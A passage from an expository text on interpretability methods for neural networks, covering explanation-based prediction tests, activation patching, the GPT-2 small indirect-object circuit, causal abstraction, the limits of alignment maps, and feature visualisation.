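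The gain may depend heavily on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five predictors, including the strong model Opus 4.8, and found no benefit from ordinary explanations by two Qwen models. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

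Even a real gain in accuracy may come from information about the task rather than about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a judge the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written while answering a question about a passage. With reasoning from a Llama model, the judge became 24 points more accurate at predicting that model's other answers and about 18 points more accurate at predicting the answers of different models, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that explanations from other models helped, though less than a model's own.

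*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used in place of people can predict a target model's outputs without explanations. In one condition, they received only a description of a classification task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the target model's behaviour. They still predicted more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets. The target model was wrong on half of the test cases, so always choosing the correct class would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language models must have reproduced at least 40% of the target model's errors, probably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

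Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another contrasted them with words such as "professor" and "faculty". Substitutes scored 71% with either method. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0", the best explanation revealed which profession each label stood for but contained no information about how the model classified anything.

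These experiments used substitutes with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. They would also be better at solving the task themselves, which would make the shortcut easier. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target model's errors and choosing tasks that substitutes can't easily solve. Those changes would improve the test, but researchers would still need to check the results with people before concluding that an explanation helps people understand a model.

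### What prediction tests miss

A person can predict a model well just from familiarity with it. Someone who has watched the digit network classify thousands of images may have noticed that it often reads narrow 0s as 1s, and can predict this error without knowing why it happens. Comparing people who were given an explanation with people who weren't largely removes the effect of familiarity from the measured gain, but familiarity can still affect each group's scores. De Regt's criterion doesn't rule out such knowledge, since he treats recognising consequences as an intuition that people acquire through practice. But knowledge gained this way may not extend to new conditions. If people begin writing with thinner pens, someone who knows why the network misreads narrow 0s may be able to work out which other digits it will now misread, while someone who has only memorised the errors will have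 to start observing again.

Understanding can also go unnoticed if a test contains only ordinary cases. For example, someone who can predict that the digit network would learn scrambled images about as well as normal ones would score no higher for it on a test of ordinary digits.

Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed only slightly, because cases that differ more often test knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. They cite an example in which a model's explanation says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people need to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. Hase and Bansal accepted altered reviews that no real reviewer would write, reasoning that the model would still respond to them and that its response was part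 of its behaviour.

Even very strange changes to the input can't reveal every difference in understanding. Someone who believes the false squaring explanation of the network that computes $x^2 - y^2$ will correctly predict its output for every pair of numbers, and will make wrong predictions only when asked about a change inside the network.

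## Finding causes by intervening inside a network

Researchers change parts inside a network to find out what causes what. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For instance, heat explains the high pressure in a sealed can of gas because the pressure would have been lower if the gas had been cooler. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the underlying idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that the effect would never have existed without its cause. People who can answer such questions are close to qualitative understanding, because they can predict how the system will respond to a change.

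### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that fixes the value of each variable from the variables that point to it. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Interventions distinguish the causes of an effect from things that only accompany it. For example, a barometer usually falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm.

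The network that computes $x^2 - y^2$ by multiplying the sum and difference of its inputs has intermediate values of 8 and 2 for the inputs 5 and 3. If we set the 8 to 0, the output becomes 0 × 2 = 0. If the network instead squared its inputs and the first intermediate value were $x^2$, the same change would give 0 − 9 = −9, so this one intervention rules out the squaring account.

Networks suit the method unusually well. As Mueller points out, a network is a complete causal graph, since its arithmetic determines how each input becomes an output. Researchers can read every activation exactly, set it to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Biologists can rarely do this with a living cell, but they have long experience of working out mechanisms that nobody designed. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers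 should study complex networks in the same way as organisms, because training rather than a programmer shapes their internal organisation. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes the steps: break the system's activity into simpler operations, find the parts that perform them, and, if possible, put the pieces back together in a model. The result resembles a causal narrative, in which parts act on one another in sequence.

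Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Anyone who knows about these units can expect the same mistake with untested labels and objects.

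The comparison with biology is weaker for choosing the parts. A heart is visibly separate from the lungs, but a single unit of a network often has no recognisable job, as Rabiza notes. Researchers therefore first have to decide which groups or patterns of units to treat as parts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a common way to intervene on a language model. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect. In Mueller's example these are "The manager", which should continue with "is", and "The managers", which should continue with "are". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called its logit, and the difference between two logits measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other. A difference of 3 makes the first word about 20 times as probable as the second. To find where the model represents the number of managers, a researcher takes these steps:

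1. Run the clean input, "The manager", and record the activations and the logit difference between "is" and "are".
2. Run the altered input, "The managers", and record the logit difference again.
3. Run the altered input once more, but replace one activation with its value from the clean run and let everything after it recompute.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

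The normalised effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference in each run. If it is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 2 after the patch, the effect is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Copying that one activation has restored four fifths of the difference between the two runs.

The effect can be above 1 if a patch overshoots the clean value, or below 0 if it pushes the model the other way, so it is not a true percentage. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that the denominator can be close to zero. With a clean value of 0.3, an altered value of 0.2 and a patched value of 0.5, the effect is 3, although hardly anything has changed.

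The altered input should remove the relevant information and change as little else as possible. Otherwise a patch may restore the behaviour for an accidental reason, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Zhao adds that an activation may not be the only cause even if patching it works, and may still matter if patching it fails. Suppose two parts both carry the information that there is one manager. If either is enough, restoring one brings back "is", but removing one from the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both, removing one destroys the behaviour, but restoring one to the altered run has no effect. Researchers therefore patch in both directions. They also use knockouts, which replace a part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs.

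### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used interventions to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

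GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At each word, an attention head assigns weights to that word and the earlier ones, and copies information from the words with the highest weights. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the output using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one part passes to another and leaves its other direct connections alone. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the two names' logits. Three of these heads attended mostly to "Mary" and raised the logit of whichever name they attended to. In a separate test on 1,000 samples, each copied the name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers next looked for heads that influence where these three attend, and then for heads that pass information to those.

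The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred, and record where |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and reduce attention to "John" |
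| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

When "John" appears for the second time, some heads detect the repetition and record the position of the first "John". Other heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy the only other name.

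Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by knocking out all the other heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three different names, which removed any information about a repeated name. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, they left all the feed-forward layers running. The model can't do the task if every one of these layers of ordinary units, which sit between the attention layers, is knocked out after the first. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between words much better than what happens to it at each word.

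### What a person who knows the story can foresee

Any English speaker would predict "Mary" without having heard of attention heads. The explanation based on attention heads is useful only if it lets people predict something they couldn't predict from knowing English.

In one such passage, a sentence about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, so both names occur twice. People still find the passage easy to complete, but a model that works by avoiding repeated names should have trouble. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

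Applied as strict rules, the three steps predict the wrong result here. If the model removed every repeated name, it would have none left and would have to guess, yet it was right about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used slightly different sentences and put the model's preference for the right name at about 89%. They also found that the average logit difference fell from 3.48 with one "Mary" to 2.12 with two and 1.23 with three. A person who reads the steps more loosely, and expects each repetition of "Mary" to weaken the preference for her name, predicts the direction of this change correctly.

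The story also lets people predict what changes inside the model will do. The heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. If we replace their output with their output for a sentence in which the repeated name stood in the other position, the name movers should avoid the position of "Mary" instead, and the preference for "Mary" should collapse. If we use a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position, little should change. When Wang and colleagues ran both experiments, the first reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, and the second by less than 8% as much.

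The model's errors are much harder to predict. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 ordinary sentences of this kind, and it chose the wrong name in 884. The published circuit made the same choice as the model in 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Overall, the circuit matched about 98.8% of the model's choices, slightly fewer than the 99.1% matched by always picking the correct name. If half the cases were errors, as in the test Hase and Bansal used with people, the circuit would match about 57%, compared with 50% for always picking the correct name.

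Part of this gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers where the two scores were equally close, the gap narrowed in several tests on larger models, but it remained for every indirect-object circuit they tried.

They then searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and added 63. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, which has no role in the original explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the same heads would have picked up from the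 word "snack", the right name returned in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. But they could not tell which property of the object matters. Someone who knows about these heads can expect the choice of object to affect the answer occasionally, but cannot predict whether a bone or a ring will cause a mistake.

### Backup parts that hide a cause

To test whether the model needs the name movers to produce the answer, Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started to copy the name. The researchers included the eight strongest of these heads in the circuit as backup name movers.

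Philosophers call this problem preemption. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) illustrates it with a diagram in which a general's signal makes a private act and a major's signal is a backup. The general's signal is the cause, but the private would have acted without it, so Hume's test misses the cause. Geneticists have the same problem when they disable a gene and the animal stays healthy because other genes compensate.

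Backups also undermine the natural inference that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers makes the backup heads more active, and more active backup heads raise the logit of "Mary". But removing the name movers doesn't make "Mary" more likely, because it also takes away the support they gave. As with the gas whose temperature and volume both increase, people can see two opposing tendencies but can't tell which is stronger without calculating.

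The problem occurs in more than one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to compensate, which makes it unclear which layer was responsible for the output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next word with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

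Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a step that rescales the activations. Removing a head usually makes their total size smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Because the amount of repair varies so much, people can't predict the effect of removing a head by applying a fixed discount, such as 70%.

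Removing several parts together can expose a backup, but there are many combinations to test. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole groups of heads, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. But when they searched for subsets that would make the two differ, they found some with gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

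### States the network never enters

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with simple geometry how this happens. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. One input gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first activation from the first input with the second activation from the second input gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

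Suppose that a later unit computes $\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1.5)$. Inside the circle, $a_1 + a_2$ is at most about 1.41, so the unit always outputs zero and plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If this pushes the network's output in the direction the researcher expected, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. Other unnatural states are harmless, for example when the later layers ignore how they differ from normal ones.

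Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, and all of them moved activations outside their natural range. They stress that this alone doesn't make the conclusions drawn from these interventions wrong. Whether it matters depends on the claim, so the researcher has to check. They also propose a training method that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

Knockouts gave a misleading result for the indirect-object circuit. Nainani and colleagues found that the isolated circuit did better than the full model on the sentences where "Mary" appears two or three times. With three occurrences, the circuit's logit difference was 3.17 and the model's was 1.23. The circuit did better because the knockouts had cut the connections that the model uses to detect the repeated "Mary". The second "John" was the only repetition the circuit could still detect, so it always avoided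 "John" and gave the right answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". A researcher who looked only at the circuit's score would have concluded that the mechanism handles repeated names easily, and would not have predicted the full model's errors.

### From one kind of prompt to another

Causal findings of this sort are established only for the inputs researchers tested. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, none of which repeated the indirect object's name before the blank. When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits in the sentences with extra occurrences of "Mary", they found all the same heads, with additional connections from the extra words, so the original explanation only needed extending. This had to be tested, because a model might equally have used different heads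 for a different form of the same task.

Barez and colleagues report that few circuits are at once small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for it. A circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, and parts of the model outside it may handle unusual cases. Some researchers now look for a separate circuit for each prompt, which can follow the model's computation more closely when that computation varies between inputs. But they can't assume that a circuit found for one prompt applies to another without some reason to think the model handles both the same way.

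Barez and colleagues also complain that studies use incompatible measures and that researchers pay more attention to whether an explanation is easy to understand than to whether it is faithful. They recommend, among other tests, a simulation test, in which people use an explanation to predict what the model will do. The experiments on the indirect-object circuit compared the model with parts of itself and didn't involve people making predictions. Testing the explanation of the circuit with people would require sentences with doubled names, sentences that the model gets wrong, or changes inside the model, because on ordinary sentences people would answer "Mary" even without the explanation.

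## When a simple causal story is true of a network

The account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a short causal story about a very long calculation. People can use such a story to predict what a network will do only if it is true of the network. This is hard to check, because nothing in a list of weights obviously corresponds to "the position of the repeated name". Causal abstraction is a precise standard for judging whether such a story is true. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model and matching interventions on the network have matching results.

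Temperature meets a similar standard in a gas. Countless arrangements of fast and slow molecules have a temperature of 360 kelvin. The gas law doesn't need to include the differences between them, because nearly all of them produce the same pressure in the same container.

### Matching interventions

The computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out the main definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), and Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied them to neural networks. Call the network $L$, for low-level, and the simple algorithm $H$, for high-level. A map $\tau$ translates each state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational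 Explanation*, write the condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. Both must end in the same place.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone does not specify where the network represents each variable. Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own group of units. The groups cannot overlap, but they need not include every unit. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, one unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Their activations are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so the pair can represent the variable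 for whether the two inputs are equal.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we suspect that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. Geiger and colleagues test this story with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the activations that supposedly hold $S$ with those from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the story is true, the network should add the source's $S$ (4 + 5 = 9) to the base's $c$ (3) and output 12.

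An output of 12 would not show that the replaced activations held $a + b$, because the network would also output 12 if they held $b + c$ or $a + c$. A source with three different numbers, such as (4, 7, 9), would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the replaced activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 17 |
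| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share that come out as the story predicts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

Even activations that have no effect on the network's output would score about 7% here, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum about that often, and in those cases the story predicts no change.

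A real network may spread $S$ over hundreds of units that also carry other quantities. Researchers then redescribe the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, make the swap in the new description and translate back. The simplest alignment maps are rotations. If the sum of two activations carries $S$ and their difference carries something else, neither unit holds $S$ on its own, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the sum on its own axis. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the story predicts.

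Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. The three numbers were still separate up to the fourth of the model's 12 layers, and the full sum was present by the eleventh. Between those layers, the story that the model starts by adding the first two numbers was more accurate than the stories that start with another pair, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But this story was only partly accurate, as the model seems to start with different pairs for different inputs.

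The story that the model adds all three numbers at once was perfectly accurate in every layer, but only because the story has no intermediate steps that could be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how detailed a story is and how faithful it is. They propose combining several simple stories and using each for the inputs it fits. The combination is more accurate, but it helps people predict the effect of a swap only if they can tell which story applies to which input.

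The test can also distinguish between networks. Geiger and colleagues studied two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every" and "not". The network that was right 88% of the time partly matched an algorithm from logic that combines the phrases step by step, but the one that was right 46% of the time did not.

### Why an unrestricted map makes every story fit

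A high score may come from the network or from the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as swaps do, and makes five assumptions:

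- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

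These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second one before training, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof builds a map that recodes the network's patterns of activations. Since every input produces its own pattern, the map can recode each one so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to $S$ then determines the value of $S$, whether or not the network ever adds $a$ and $b$. A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused pattern of activations. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the map sends it to a pattern from which the network outputs 12. If a different algorithm required 7, the map would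 send it to a pattern that leads to 7. Each output has more suitable patterns than there are combinations to translate, so there are always enough unused patterns.

The map has to encode what the algorithm would output after every swap, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. Philosophers encountered a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. An early answer was that some mapping must connect the object's states to the program's. John Searle objected that, on a loose enough mapping, the wall behind him was running a word processor. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the mapping must meet stricter conditions.

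The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. One test used a small network that receives four items and reports whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With rotations, the story that the network compares each pair separately fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. With flexible non-linear maps, the story fitted almost perfectly in all three layers. These maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. But for another story, in which the network first copies the first item, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough.

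The researchers also used sentences like those from the indirect-object task, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". In their story, the model records in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. With non-linear maps, the story reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The researchers had trained the maps on a million swaps with the correct answers, so the maps could learn the task themselves.

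Simpler maps were more informative. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to get the task right at around training step 3,000. The most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Less complex maps reached a perfect fit only as training went on. Rotations came close only for the fully trained model, and their fit roughly followed the model's performance on the task. Training therefore reduced how complex a map had to be to fit well, which could not have been seen from the accuracy of a powerful map alone.

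### Many explanations of one small network

Several stories can fit one network even with much simpler maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and outputting 1 if either holds.

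The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

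As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, apart from small random variations the researchers added, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. When they trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large language models,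 but say that someone would have to show this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one underlying explanation, which consists of its own computations over its learned representations. This is compatible with the counts if the usual tests are too weak to single out that explanation.

### Stricter tests

Most researchers already restrict alignment maps to rotations or other linear maps, which add up activations with fixed weights. The triviality theorem does not apply to these maps. They suit networks that represent features as directions, but growing evidence suggests that networks also encode some information in other ways, which a linear map would miss.

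Linear maps can also make a false story fit. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. A language model correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A direction $n$ in the model represents grammatical number and controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Suppose we add a unit $g$ that is −2 when the subject is "man" and 2 when it is "woman". This unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A map that rotates the axes by 45 degrees lets us swap the sum $g + n$ while leaving the difference $g - n$ unchanged.

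For "man", the sum is −2 − 1 = −3 and the difference is −2 + 1 = −1. For "woman", the sum is 2 − 1 = 1. If we give the "man" sentence the sum from the "woman" sentence, it has a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, so $g = 0$ and $n = 1$, and the model continues with "are". The subject's gender doesn't control whether the verb is plural, but the swap makes it look as if it does, because the map uses information from a unit that has no effect on the output to change a direction that does affect it.

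Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find real examples in models doing verb agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. In the thought experiment, changing $g$ by itself would expose the parasite, because the verb would stay the same.

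Another option is to penalise complicated maps, but it is hard to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. Researchers never agreed how powerful a probe could be before it was learning the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, more than one explanation remained even when the simplest were preferred, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Comparing the network with an untrained one avoids setting an absolute limit on complexity. If the same kind of map fits random weights just as well, the fit is not evidence about what the network learned.

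Researchers can also choose in advance which part of the network should match each variable in the causal story, then train the network to fit the story, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes. This can produce a network with a known causal structure, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, and a score near 0 means they are nearly always distinguishable.

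One test of the method used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

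With this method, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way. But the method doesn't identify the shared explanation or eliminate rival explanations that really differ. The two "exclusive or" algorithms both fit the same small network, but they would still count as different if another network implemented only one of them.

People who want to predict a network's behaviour benefit most from requiring that the story and its map work on new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about what a network computes. The codebook in the triviality proof is an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and a separate entry for each case.

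Sutter and colleagues tried this with the indirect-object sentences. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but the names could be familiar, and the maps still fitted models with random weights. When the test used only new names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still fitted perfectly and a rotation fitted fairly well. The result therefore depends heavily on which new cases are used. Testing on new names would not rule out every false story, though. In the thought experiment about gender, the idle unit would also respond to "king" and "queen", so the parasite would pass the test.

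### When a causal story is satisfying

People tend to expect a phenomenon to have one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues connect this to the psychological need for closure, the wish for a definite answer. Someone who finds that a clear causal story about a network passes an intervention test may well stop looking. At that point they know only that they understand the story and that at least one map makes it fit, and thousands of other stories might fit too.

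Having several stories that fit is a less serious problem for qualitative understanding than having a false one that passes. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Similarly, two people who believe different stories about the "exclusive or" network can both correctly predict its outputs, and each can predict the results of swaps in the places where their own story fits. They would be wrong only if they insisted that their story describes the only way the network works.

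A story that fits because of a powerful map doesn't let people predict the result of a swap. They would need to know which activations to change and how, and that information is in the map, which may be as hard to follow as the network. The story can even make their predictions worse. Someone who learned that the indirect-object story fits an untrained Pythia model with 100% accuracy would expect the model to complete ordinary sentences with the right name, when it could only guess.

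## Pictures of neurons and representations

Many people find a mechanism easier to reason about when they can see it, as physicists did with Schrödinger's wave equation. Researchers can only observe a neural network as numbers, so they have to construct the pictures. They can generate an image that one unit responds to strongly, colour the pixels that affected an output, or plot the activations for many inputs as points on a page. These pictures all leave out most of the numbers, and a picture can look clear even when it has little to do with how the network works.

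### How feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, but here the weights stay fixed and a program adjusts the image:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate for each pixel whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the activation.
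4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat, often several thousand times.

On its own, this procedure usually gives images that people can't read. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show one for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise. Most versions of the method therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

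$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big].$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $R(x)$ gets. The result, $x^*$, is the image that makes the expression in brackets largest. One common choice of $R$ adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, a sum that is large for speckle and small for smooth areas.

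A three-pixel example shows what the penalty does. Each pixel can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a unit gives the pixels weights of 3, −1 and 3. The image with the highest activation is white, black, white, which scores 6. Three white pixels score 5. The differences between neighbours add up to 2 in the striped image and 0 in the white one. After subtracting the penalty, the striped image still scores higher with $\lambda = 0.25$, by 5.5 to 5, but the white image scores higher with $\lambda = 1$, by 5 to 4. The picture then has a white pixel in the middle, even though making that pixel white lowers the unit's activation.

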